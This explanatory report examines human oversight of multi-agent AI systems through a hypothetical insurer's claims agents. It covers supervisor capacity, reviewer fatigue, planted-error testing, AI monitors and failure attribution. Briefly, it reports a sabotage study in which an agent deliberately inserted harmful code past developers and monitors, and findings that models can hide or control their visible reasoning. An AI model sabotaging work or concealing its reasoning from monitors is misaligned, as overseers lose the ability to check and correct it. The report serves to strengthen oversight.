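A claims handler who corrects a wrong refusal helps one customer but does not fix the fault that caused it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight, which the handler exercised, corrects or halts individual outputs. Systemic oversight changes the AI system, the task or the organisation to prevent further harm. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. One person can work in more than one layer.

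At the insurer, the handler overrides the refusal, the supervisor has the field redefined, and a compliance officer may order a review of past refusals. This works only if each passes on the information the others need. If a handler corrects three refusals a day without reporting them, those customers are satisfied but the supervisor doesn't see the pattern.

The supervisor also has to escalate decisions outside the role, such as whether to compensate everyone affected or report the fault to a regulator. The insurer should name the person who makes these decisions and let the supervisor keep the agents stopped until that person decides. Otherwise the agents will keep sending the wrong letters while managers discuss what to do.

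After an incident, the supervisor has to find all the affected claims, not only the one behind the complaint. Staff would search for claims that were refused for lapsed cover and filed after the policy ended, use activity logs to see how the agents handled them, and read the customers' accounts to find losses that happened before that date. The supervisor then assigns the repair, has someone test the whole process and decides when to restart it. The team that made the repair shouldn't decide this alone, because its tests may cover only its own agent.

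### Five conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must designate and train people. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so appointing a supervisor is not enough. To monitor successfully, the supervisor must have the relevant information available, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene successfully, the supervisor must be capable of acting, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

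Consider a head of claims who has received the title of supervisor and a dashboard, but none of the arrangements described above:

| Condition | The head of claims' position | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Sees each agent's accuracy and the number of refusals, but not the customers' accounts | No |
| The supervisor detects it | Sees a refusal rate that has looked the same since launch | No |
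| The supervisor interprets it correctly | Knows claims well, but not how the assessment agent uses "claim date" | Partly |
| The supervisor is capable of acting | Can judge a claim, but needs the IT department's consent to stop an agent | Partly |
| A suitable action is feasible | IT can stop the agents, but nobody is ready to assess claims by hand | Partly |

This supervisor would probably learn of the fault from a complaint and then have to persuade another department to act. Clear definitions, samples of finished claims, the power to stop the systems directly, and trained assessors would remove most of these obstacles.

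A supervisor's willingness to act is harder to provide. Gaube and colleagues count it as part of the capability to act, and warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of AI output. If the head of claims earns a bonus for fast decisions, every pause puts that bonus at risk. The insurer would have to exclude stoppages from the target or give the supervision to someone else.

The five conditions are a sensible checklist, but Gaube and colleagues have not measured how much harm their framework prevents. They applied a template based on it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template helped clarify responsibilities, and in the hiring case it revealed that each of two designated overseers might leave the work to the other. They also warn that real-time oversight may be impractical when many agents interact, and that such systems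 may need guardrails before deployment. The claims supervisor's work before launch is therefore particularly important.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

Software developers provide some early evidence of how people do this work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used software agents for work at least once a week, 12 used them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and grouped the answers by theme.

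They found that developers used four forms of oversight. With "a priori control", developers set limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete. In co-planning, they worked out a plan with the agent and divided the job into small pieces. In real-time monitoring, they watched the agent and intervened during the run, and in post hoc review they checked the result afterwards.

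The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterward and rarely monitored agents in real time. When an agent went wrong midway, redirecting it was often unreliable, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. How closely developers reviewed the work depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Asking an agent to fix a mistake created more work, because the agent might change other parts of the code and the developer had to review everything again.

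To save time, developers judged an agent's work by its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output and trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for a person to check fully. At the insurer, however, a supervisor using all four would still miss the wrong date. The plan for deciding claims is sensible, each agent passes its tests, the letter reads well, and a supervisor who doesn't know the intake software would have to trust its dates.

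The study relies on what 17 developers said about their own work, so it can't show how common these habits are or how many errors they let through. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous computing resources. The before, during and after questions also shaped the four categories. Most importantly, the developers gave agents fairly small tasks, which made real-time monitoring less necessary. The claims supervisor has a harder job because the agents belong to three teams and their mistakes reach customers.

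### A model job description

The following description is an illustration for the hypothetical insurer, not an industry standard or a legal template.

| Claims process supervisor | |
|---|---|
| Scope | The household claims process from the customer's form to the letter or payment, including every agent, handoff and outside supplier |
| Duties | Approve the purpose and limits; maintain the field definitions; set approval points; read a weekly sample of finished claims; act on alerts and complaints; escalate decisions beyond the role; lead incident reviews |
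| Powers | Stop or pause any agent without asking for consent; block changes; revoke access; hold letters; switch to manual work; obtain records from every team and supplier; decide when to restart |
| Time | At least half of each working week, with no targets for processing speed; the insurer reviews this whenever it adds an agent or the number of claims rises |
| Training | How each agent works and commonly fails; policy terms; regular practice in assessing claims by hand; two rehearsals of a full shutdown each year |
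| Deputies | Two named people with the same training and powers; the rota names one person in charge at any time; if that person is unreachable, the system holds every action that needs approval |
| Right to refuse deployment | The supervisor may refuse to launch or restart the process and gives reasons in writing; only the chief executive may overrule the refusal, also in writing, and then becomes accountable for that decision; the insurer may not penalise a refusal made in good faith |

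## How many systems one person can supervise

The model job description gives the claims supervisor at least half of each working week to supervise the agents. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agents need attention and how long each interruption lasts. Robotics researchers studied the same problem in the early 2000s, when robots could work alone for a while and their operators had time to look after other robots.

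### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure of how far a robot stretches human attention. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculated it from two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person then needs to restore it. The estimate is

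*fan-out* = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

Fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise, is the time a system can run unattended divided by the time it then needs attention, plus one for the system left running. If each system runs for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the person can deal with five others before returning to the first, so the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6.

Six systems at 2 minutes each fill the whole 12-minute cycle, which leaves the person no time to rest or think. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four systems would take up 67% of the cycle and five 83%, so four is a more realistic limit.

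Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time (*WT*) to the formula:

*fan-out* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

A system may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. A two-minute wait cuts the estimate from 6 systems to 10/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones on a bombing mission. Including waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. The estimate was still 36% lower when the software was highly automated and operators dealt only with exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell present even the lower figures as upper limits, not predictions of what a person will manage.

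Fan-out depends on the performance an organisation will accept as well as on the supervisor's ability. A lower standard lengthens the neglect time and so raises the estimate, even though the supervisor is no more capable. Greater autonomy doesn't always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works alone for longer but needs its instructions in formal logic, which could take so long to write that the operator gains nothing.

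### Why connected systems break the formula

Crandall and colleagues' formula applies to independent robots, meaning that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The insurer's agents don't meet the second condition. If the intake team changes the meaning of a date field, the assessment agent may start making mistakes at once, even if the supervisor checked it a minute earlier and expected it to need no attention for ten minutes.

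Repairs also take longer. Suppose the supervisor spends 2 minutes correcting one agent and then has to spend 2 minutes checking each of the other two. The interaction time is then 6 minutes, and the fan-out is 10/6 + 1, or about 2.7, which is less than the three agents in the process.

The formula also works only if someone can see when performance drops. The insurer's date fault never triggers an alert, so a supervisor who measured neglect time from alerts would calculate a very high fan-out for a process that refuses valid claims every day.

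A supervisor's attention is divided among all the systems they oversee, even if those systems share no data. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can search the records, ask the person supervising them, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing information. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

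Each failed search makes another one less worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the information is in the records, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the probability that the next search succeeds is

*pα*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Suppose an intake agent is searching a customer's emails for a missing date of loss. There is a 50% chance that the emails contain the date and, if they do, a 50% chance that each search finds it. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. At some point the agent should ask a person, but when to ask also depends on the other agents, because each question may delay an answer that another agent needs more urgently.

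Wang and colleagues prove that a policy for when to ask the supervisor cannot be optimal if it treats each task separately. They propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules. Their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it accounts for delay but not for an overloaded supervisor's mistakes.

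### How many results one person can check

Fan-out counts systems, but a supervisor also has to check what they produce. If a proper check takes 3 minutes, checking the insurer's 1,000 daily claims takes 50 hours. One person working 8 hours without a break can check 160 claims, or 16%. If that person spends only 70% of the day on checks, the number falls to 112.

If the insurer requires a check of every claim and has one reviewer, the backlog grows by 840 claims a day. After five days it reaches 4,200 claims, which would take that reviewer more than 26 working days to clear. Reid and colleagues warn of this condition, called oversight saturation, in which systems act faster than the people overseeing them can check.

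The insurer can slow the agents, add reviewers or accept that many claims will go unchecked. If it does none of these, the reviewer may check less carefully to keep up. One person could get through all 1,000 claims in a day by spending less than 29 seconds on each, but that is hardly enough time to read the letter, let alone the customer's account.

Checking 16% of claims still helps find recurring faults. Suppose the date fault affects 30 of the day's claims. A random sample of 160 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them, so a reviewer who recognises the mistake can report it on the first day. On average, though, the sample includes only about five of the 30. The other 25 or so customers will receive wrong refusals unless the insurer holds the letters until someone has investigated.

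### An experiment with parallel coding agents

Better software can help one person follow more agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Most worked with two to four sessions at a time, and eight reported three, the most common number. One had delegated small, isolated problems to 20 sessions. The developers described missing agents' questions and forgetting what they had told each agent to do.

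Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which plans tasks so that agents don't interfere with one another, records what each agent does and shows on a dashboard which ones need attention. They recruited 16 developers within their company to try it. Each spent 20 minutes on one programming project with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes on a similar project without it, and the researchers varied the order. Both projects consisted of six tasks. The averages were:

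| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Agents the developer expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help, out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Felt in control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
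| Redirected agents successfully, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Felt confident when intervening, out of 7 | 3.69 | 3.81 | No |
| Trusted the output, out of 7 | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |
| Felt confident delegating without watching, out of 7 | 4.06 | 4.63 | No |

ParallelPilot helped developers notice sooner when an agent needed them, which reduced the kind of waiting that most limited the capacity of Cummings and Mitchell's operators. But a developer who notices that an agent needs help may still not know what to do. Some developers said they lost touch with the details once the dashboard kept track for them, and one called this "giving up my internal representation". When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference.

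With only 16 participants, the study could have missed modest improvements in control or trust. The gain of 1.44 agents in expected capacity is also the developers' own forecast after a short trial, and 15 of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. More importantly for the insurer, neither project required code review, so the developers could run more agents without spending the 3 minutes per result that limit the claims reviewer.

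### Surveys of mental fatigue

A 20-minute trial can't show how people cope with this work over months. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, reports a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. The survey asked whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Among those who used AI, 14% said yes.

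Workers felt more productive with two AI tools than with one, and slightly more so with three, but less productive with four or more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*. Oversight was the most tiring way of working with AI. Those whose tools needed a lot of direct monitoring reported more mental effort and fatigue, and 19% more information overload. Workers with "brain fry" scored 39% higher on a measure of major errors.

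This finding doesn't establish a limit of three agents per supervisor. The survey counted tools, which could include a chatbot used twice a week, and it relied on workers' own judgement of their productivity and errors. It also took place only in January 2026, so it can't show whether oversight caused the fatigue or whether, for example, people in demanding jobs both used more tools and felt more tired.

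In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. They recruited the developers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

They found, most usefully for the insurer, that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. A claims handler who reads every letter carefully may likewise approve an agent's request for a customer's medical file without thinking about it.

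Wu and colleagues wanted a range of practices rather than a representative sample, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general. They also discarded 380 of 583 responses, mostly because people had answered too fast. That probably made the data more reliable but may also have removed some people who approve things quickly.

### Why attention fails

Fatigue is only one reason reviewers miss errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to argue that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. A claims handler who reads the system's answer, "loss 3 July, cover ended 30 June", before the customer's account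 will tend to read that account with July in mind.

Approval fatigue comes from repetition. After two hundred requests that turned out to be fine, a handler may approve the next one without reading it, even if the handler is well rested and knows the work.

Loss of skill takes longer. People who seldom assess claims themselves get less practice at noticing when something is odd, and new staff may never learn to. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called this an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over.

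*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues from earlier studies, many of them about other kinds of automation, and doesn't measure how quickly people get worse at supervising AI agents. But it makes clear that the insurer needs more than one remedy. Breaks and rotation help with fatigue but don't restore lost skills, which require practice on real claims. To reduce automation bias, the insurer can hide the agent's decision until the handler has read the customer's account and entered a date of loss.

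### Limiting the workload

Bedard and colleagues recommend limiting the number of agents each worker oversees, according to Search Engine Journal. A cap on minutes of supervision would suit the insurer better, because one agent that needs constant attention can take more time than five that rarely do. Some evidence supports setting the cap below a person's maximum. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots, and their results suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below full capacity.

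A cap on how many claims a reviewer checks works only if the insurer decides in advance what happens to the claims above it. If the reviewer stops after 112 claims and the agents still send the remaining letters, the cap protects only the reviewer, because customers receive letters nobody has checked. The supervisor therefore has to be able to hold letters or slow the agents, using the powers in the job description.

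Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, when short of staff, can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass a case to a person. This keeps the queue manageable, but staffing then partly determines which cases a person sees. At the insurer, the supervisor should decide whether to loosen a threshold, because doing so means accepting more unchecked mistakes.

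Sorting claims by risk makes better use of the reviewer's time. Suppose 100 of the day's 1,000 claims are refusals, including the 30 with the wrong date. A reviewer who checks every refusal will see all 30, compared with about five in a random sample of 160 claims. The insurer should sort by the harm a mistake could do rather than by the assessment agent's confidence, which doesn't account for errors in the date it received.

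Checking 100 refusals a day leaves time for only 12 of the other 900 claims, or 60 over a five-day week. A fault that affected 1% of these other claims would have about a 45% chance of appearing in the week's sample. The insurer would be well protected against wrongful refusals but might take weeks to discover that it was underpaying some customers.

### Testing the people who check

The insurer also needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. It can measure this by adding invented claims with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. Long and colleagues cite a study in which an agent deliberately inserted harmful code into the work of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect it.

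The planted claims must contain the kinds of mistakes the insurer fears. A missing signature is easy to spot, but a filing date entered as the date of loss tests whether the reviewer reads the customer's account. Reviewers should know that the insurer runs such tests but not which claims are invented, and the software must block any letter or payment on those claims. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

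Without planted errors, the insurer might judge its reviewers by their override rate, the share of the agents' decisions that they change. A low rate is ambiguous, because it can mean that the agents are usually right or that the reviewers aren't looking. If reviewers rarely change a correct decision, then

*override rate* ≈ *agents' error rate* × *share of errors caught*.

An override rate of 2% could mean that the agents are wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches every error, or that they are wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches a fifth of the errors. Planting errors for the reviewer to find helps to distinguish the two. If the reviewer catches 90% of the planted errors, a 2% override rate suggests that the agents are wrong about 2.2% of the time, provided that real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones.

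A target for overrides would make the measure useless, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions. The target could also penalise good supervision. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. Someone who counted only rejected requests would think these users had stopped paying attention.

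Response times are also hard to interpret. If a proper check takes 3 minutes and a reviewer approves most refusals within 10 seconds, the supervisor should find out why. The reviewer may be overloaded, or the claims may be simple. Long response times can reflect careful reading or an interruption. Response times are most informative alongside planted errors, since a reviewer who works quickly and still finds them doesn't need to slow down.

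### Using AI to monitor AI

Another proposal is to have an AI monitor read every result and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Some software developers already work in a similar way. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed review to agents more extensively than any other supervisory task. They still looked at the code themselves after several rounds of automated review, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

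A monitor could help the reviewer catch many more wrong results. Suppose there are 59 wrong results per 1,000 claims, as estimated earlier, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong results and 6% of the correct ones. The reviewer would receive about 104 claims, including 47 wrong results, which is within the daily limit of 112. A random sample of 112 claims would include only six or seven wrong results.

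This calculation holds only if the monitor makes different mistakes from the agents it checks. If it reads only the record the assessment agent read, it will pass all 30 refusals with the wrong date. Of the 87 wrong results on such a day, it would flag about 46 and miss 41, including those 30. A monitor built on another company's model might do no better, because different models share many errors and because the wrong date comes from the record itself.

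The monitor could even make the fault harder to find. One reviewer doesn't have time to check 104 flagged claims and 100 refusals, so the insurer may be tempted to no longer check every refusal. The reviewer would then see the claims the monitor selected and only about eight others a day. Those eight would have roughly a one-in-four chance of including a claim with the wrong date, rising to about three in four over a five-day week. A random sample of 160 claims would almost certainly have included one on the first day.

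People may also ignore the monitor when it is right. In the sabotage study that Long and colleagues cite, 56% of developers accepted the harmful code even when a monitor warned them. Some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

The insurer can reduce the risk of shared errors by giving the monitor different evidence. A monitor that also reads the customer's own description could catch a wrong date. The supervisor should plant errors to test the monitor as well as the reviewers, and have a person check every refusal until the monitor has reliably caught this kind of mistake. If one reviewer can't check every refusal and handle the flagged claims, the insurer needs a second reviewer or fewer claims per day.

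## Tracing a combined harm to its causes

When a complaint or a check exposes a wrong refusal, the supervisor has to find out how it happened and who answers for the systems involved. Causal attribution means finding which system, step or handoff produced the outcome, and principal attribution means finding the person or organisation on whose authority a system acted. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate problems, each of which can arise in three ways.

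### How causal attribution fails

Incomplete records are the simplest obstacle. Each of the insurer's agents holds only part of a claim's history. If the intake team deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer complains after 40, nobody can show what the assessment agent received. Logs that survive can also be useless, for example when each team gives the same claim a different reference number and nobody can match the entries.

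Even with a complete log, the decisive step can be hard to identify. A strange entry may show where an error began or only where it became visible, and a later agent may already have corrected it. In experiments, software that can read the whole log still often picks the wrong step, which casts doubt on Reid and colleagues' expectation that better record-keeping will solve this problem too.

Better records don't help when no single step is decisive. Suppose the insurer's agents also settle payouts, and the insurer lets each agent reduce a payment by up to 5% for a good reason. The intake agent records the lower end of a plumber's estimate, the assessment agent deducts something for wear, and the letter agent offers faster payment of a slightly smaller sum. Each takes off 4%, so the customer receives 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 88.5%, of the full amount. On a loss of £2,000, that is £1,769.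 If the insurer counts any shortfall above 5% as an underpayment, correcting one agent would not prevent the underpayment, because the other two would still take off about 7.8%.

This is diffuse causation, in which an investigator can attribute the harm only to all the participating agents together. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which roles will be accountable, instead of relying entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

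### The burst pipe claim in the log

A minimal log of the burst pipe claim might look like this:

| Time on 3 July | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | claims-service | Form read, claim date 3 July |
| 10:02:14 | claims-service | Policy found, cover ended 30 June |
| 10:02:15 | claims-service | Claim refused, no cover on claim date |
| 10:02:19 | claims-service | Refusal letter sent |

Every entry is accurate, and anyone who reads them in order will probably conclude that the refusal was correct. The log doesn't even show which agent did what, because all three use the same account. A fuller log would give each agent an identity and record what it received, what it passed on and how it understood the date:

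| Agent and version | Received | Passed on | Meaning given to "claim date" |
|---|---|---|---|
| intake-07, version 3.2 | Claim form | Claim date: 3 July | The day the customer filed the claim |
| assessment-02, version 5.0 | Claim date: 3 July | Decision: refuse, no cover | The day the pipe burst |
| letter-11, version 2.4 | Decision: refuse, no cover | Letter to the customer | Not used |

The identities show which agent took each action. Reid and colleagues advise giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical copies apart. The supervisor can also use the version numbers to look for other claims that the same versions handled.

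The structured handoff shows that the date reached the assessment agent unchanged, which rules out a copying error. It doesn't explain the refusal, though, because the date also matches the form.

The explanation is in the last column, which shows that two agents gave one field different meanings. Reid and colleagues use the term interpretation logging for recording what each agent inferred as well as what it received. Software could compare these entries and hold any claim in which they differ, which would have stopped the letter. The entries have to be specific, because one like "Claim understood" would be no use.

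An interpretation entry is still the agent's own account, which may not match how the agent used the date. The insurer can test it with a replay, running the assessment again with 24 June in the field and nothing else changed. If the agent accepts the claim, the date made the difference. AI models can give different answers to the same input, so the insurer should run both versions several times.

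People also have to be able to use the log. Reid and colleagues suggest periodically asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in completed work, and measuring their accuracy and the time they take.

### Why "which agent failed?" has no single answer

Replays may show that more than one correction prevents the refusal. If the intake agent supplies 24 June, the assessment agent accepts the claim. If the insurer leaves 3 July in the field but tells the assessment agent that this is the filing date, the agent can look for the date of loss in the customer's description and accept the claim.

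Researchers settle such ties by convention. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and choose the earliest if there are several. By that rule, the intake agent failed. But both it and the assessment agent did what their teams had asked, so neither failed if failing means departing from instructions. The omission was that nobody defined the field before launch, a period that the log of an individual claim doesn't cover.

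The useful answer depends on what the supervisor needs it for. To find other affected customers, the supervisor needs the versions of both agents, since the fault arises only when they work together. To decide who is accountable, the supervisor needs to know whose job it was to define the field. If that is written down, it is in the organisation's records of people's duties.

### From the agent to an accountable person

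Principal attribution can fail when agents share credentials. In the minimal log, all three agents act through "claims-service", so an investigator can't link an action to one agent, let alone to a person.

An agent that serves several people causes a different problem. Suppose the letter agent has its own account but writes for the household, motor and travel departments. If the log doesn't record which department requested each letter, the investigator can identify the agent but not the principal.

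The assessment agent may also have a unique identity that nobody has linked to an accountable person, or that is linked to someone who left last year. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. They also advise managing agents through the organisation's normal system for identities and access, rather than letting them use employees' logins. The technology for this is mature, so these failures are avoidable within one organisation.

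### Experiments on automatic failure attribution

Reading logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, a widely used benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which experts labeled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. In 2025, their best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

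Several methods from 2026 do much better, partly because they follow the work from one agent to another. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces it back through the handoffs, and through distinctive numbers and names that recur in different agents' records. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 reading the logs, it found the right agent in 69.6% of cases and the exact step in 46.2%. The model also had the correct answer to each task, much as an investigator at the insurer would know from the complaint that the pipe burst in June.

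*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported the best of these results, 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the exact step. Its method maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. In one example, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but another left that film out of the comparison, so the final answer was five films instead of six. The method correctly picked the comparison as the decisive step, because the right information was available by then.

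Better models account for part of the progress. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked Claude Opus 5 to find the error, and it named the right step in 50.8% of the short logs they used from the benchmark and 35.7% of the long ones. But the method matters too. GLM-5.2, the model behind Deng and colleagues' best result, found the exact step only 17.9% of the time when they had it judge each log in one go.

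The highest score of all comes from a much simpler program. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained it on labelled failures to recognise the words and character sequences that set the decisive step apart from the others. Its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of failure, as a comparison with the other methods shows:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Researchers | Exact step found |
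|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257, each with one planted error | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| Who&When | 184, with natural errors | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | 218, with natural errors | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| LongRCA | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | Luo and colleagues | 23.6% |

According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro inserts one error into a successful run and keeps the run only if it then fails. This makes the cause certain, but the wording of a planted error may give it away. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compared a simple word-based classifier with GPT-4.1. The classifier located more of the planted errors than GPT-4.1 did (65.7% against 48.1%), but far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%).

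When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in the planted failures, their program still found 86.8% of the errors, so it doesn't depend only on obvious vocabulary. It did much worse on agent frameworks left out of its training, where it chose the right step in 49.0% of runs, about the same as always choosing the last step.

The labels are also uncertain, so some answers that count as wrong on Who&When may be defensible. Zhang and colleagues found that several agents often made mistakes in the same run, and their expert annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this with a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled cases that allows more than one perspective on who failed.

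These tools are currently more useful for listing likely causes than for identifying the cause. On another set of 126 natural failures, the program by Duan and colleagues ranked the labelled step first only 37.5% of the time, but ranked it in the top three 77.8% of the time. A shortlist of three would save a supervisor a lot of reading in a log of 150 steps, but it would hardly help with the insurer's three agents. A tool that always picks one step would also pick one for the underpaid claim, where no step is decisive.

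### Models that show less of their reasoning

Logs often include a model's reasoning text, where an investigator may look for the misunderstanding. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

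Comparing two dates is easy, so the assessment agent may not state in its reasoning what it takes "claim date" to mean. The insurer should require the agent to record its interpretation as a separate entry, and test that interpretation with replays.

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues had seven small open models read failure logs, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to locate the error from the models' internal activity. One of the models, Qwen 7B, named the right step in at most 14.3% of short logs when asked directly, while a probe found it in 47.6%. The insurer could use this technique only on a model whose internals it can access, and it would need labelled failures to train the probe. The models in the study were reading about other agents' mistakes, so the result doesn't show that a probe could recover what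 the assessment agent understood by "claim date".

### Dividing control so that someone is always responsible

Attribution usually begins after a failure, but Mohsen and Naumov ask how to divide decisions beforehand so that every harmful outcome has someone responsible for it (*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, 2026). They describe a process as a network of positions, with one agent choosing what happens next at each position. An agent is responsible for a harm if, at some position on the path to that harm, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did.

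In the paper's main example, three factories must each dump waste in a lake. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die, and the death of fish in any lake counts as the harm. When the factories choose simultaneously, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive, because the other two may pick the same lake, so no factory is ever responsible for the harm.

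Taking turns helps in some cases. If factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses B, factory 3 can save all the fish by choosing C, so it is responsible if it chooses A. But if factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C, fish will die whatever factory 3 does. Factory 2 could have chosen B, but that would not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because factory 3 might then have chosen A. By this definition nobody is responsible, and the same is true of four of the six harmful outcomes. Mohsen and Naumov call this a responsibility gap.

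A process without such outcomes is gap-free. The factories' process becomes gap-free if one company controls factories 2 and 3, because it can always send their waste to the two lakes that factory 1 didn't use. Putting factories 1 and 2 under one company doesn't work, because factory 3 still chooses after them.

Mohsen and Naumov also define a stricter standard, *k*-oversight, under which at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. They illustrate it with six factories that act in turn. Each lake is within reach of four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. If a single AI agent ran all six factories, it could always prevent the harm, so the process would be gap-free, but the fish would depend on one unreliable agent.

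Now suppose one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either can put one load in each lake. The other can then add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three, so the fish survive. If fish die, each agent could have prevented it, so the process has 2-oversight.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, then some division among just *k* agents does. The proof ranks each position by how many avoidable mistakes separate it from inevitable harm. Each agent controls all the positions of one rank. A single choice can lower the rank by at most one, and the agent making the choice always has an option that doesn't lower the rank. Harm therefore requires an avoidable mistake from each of the *k* agents. Mohsen and Naumov also give an algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists, in time polynomial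 in the size of the process. For the three factories, no division achieves 2-oversight.

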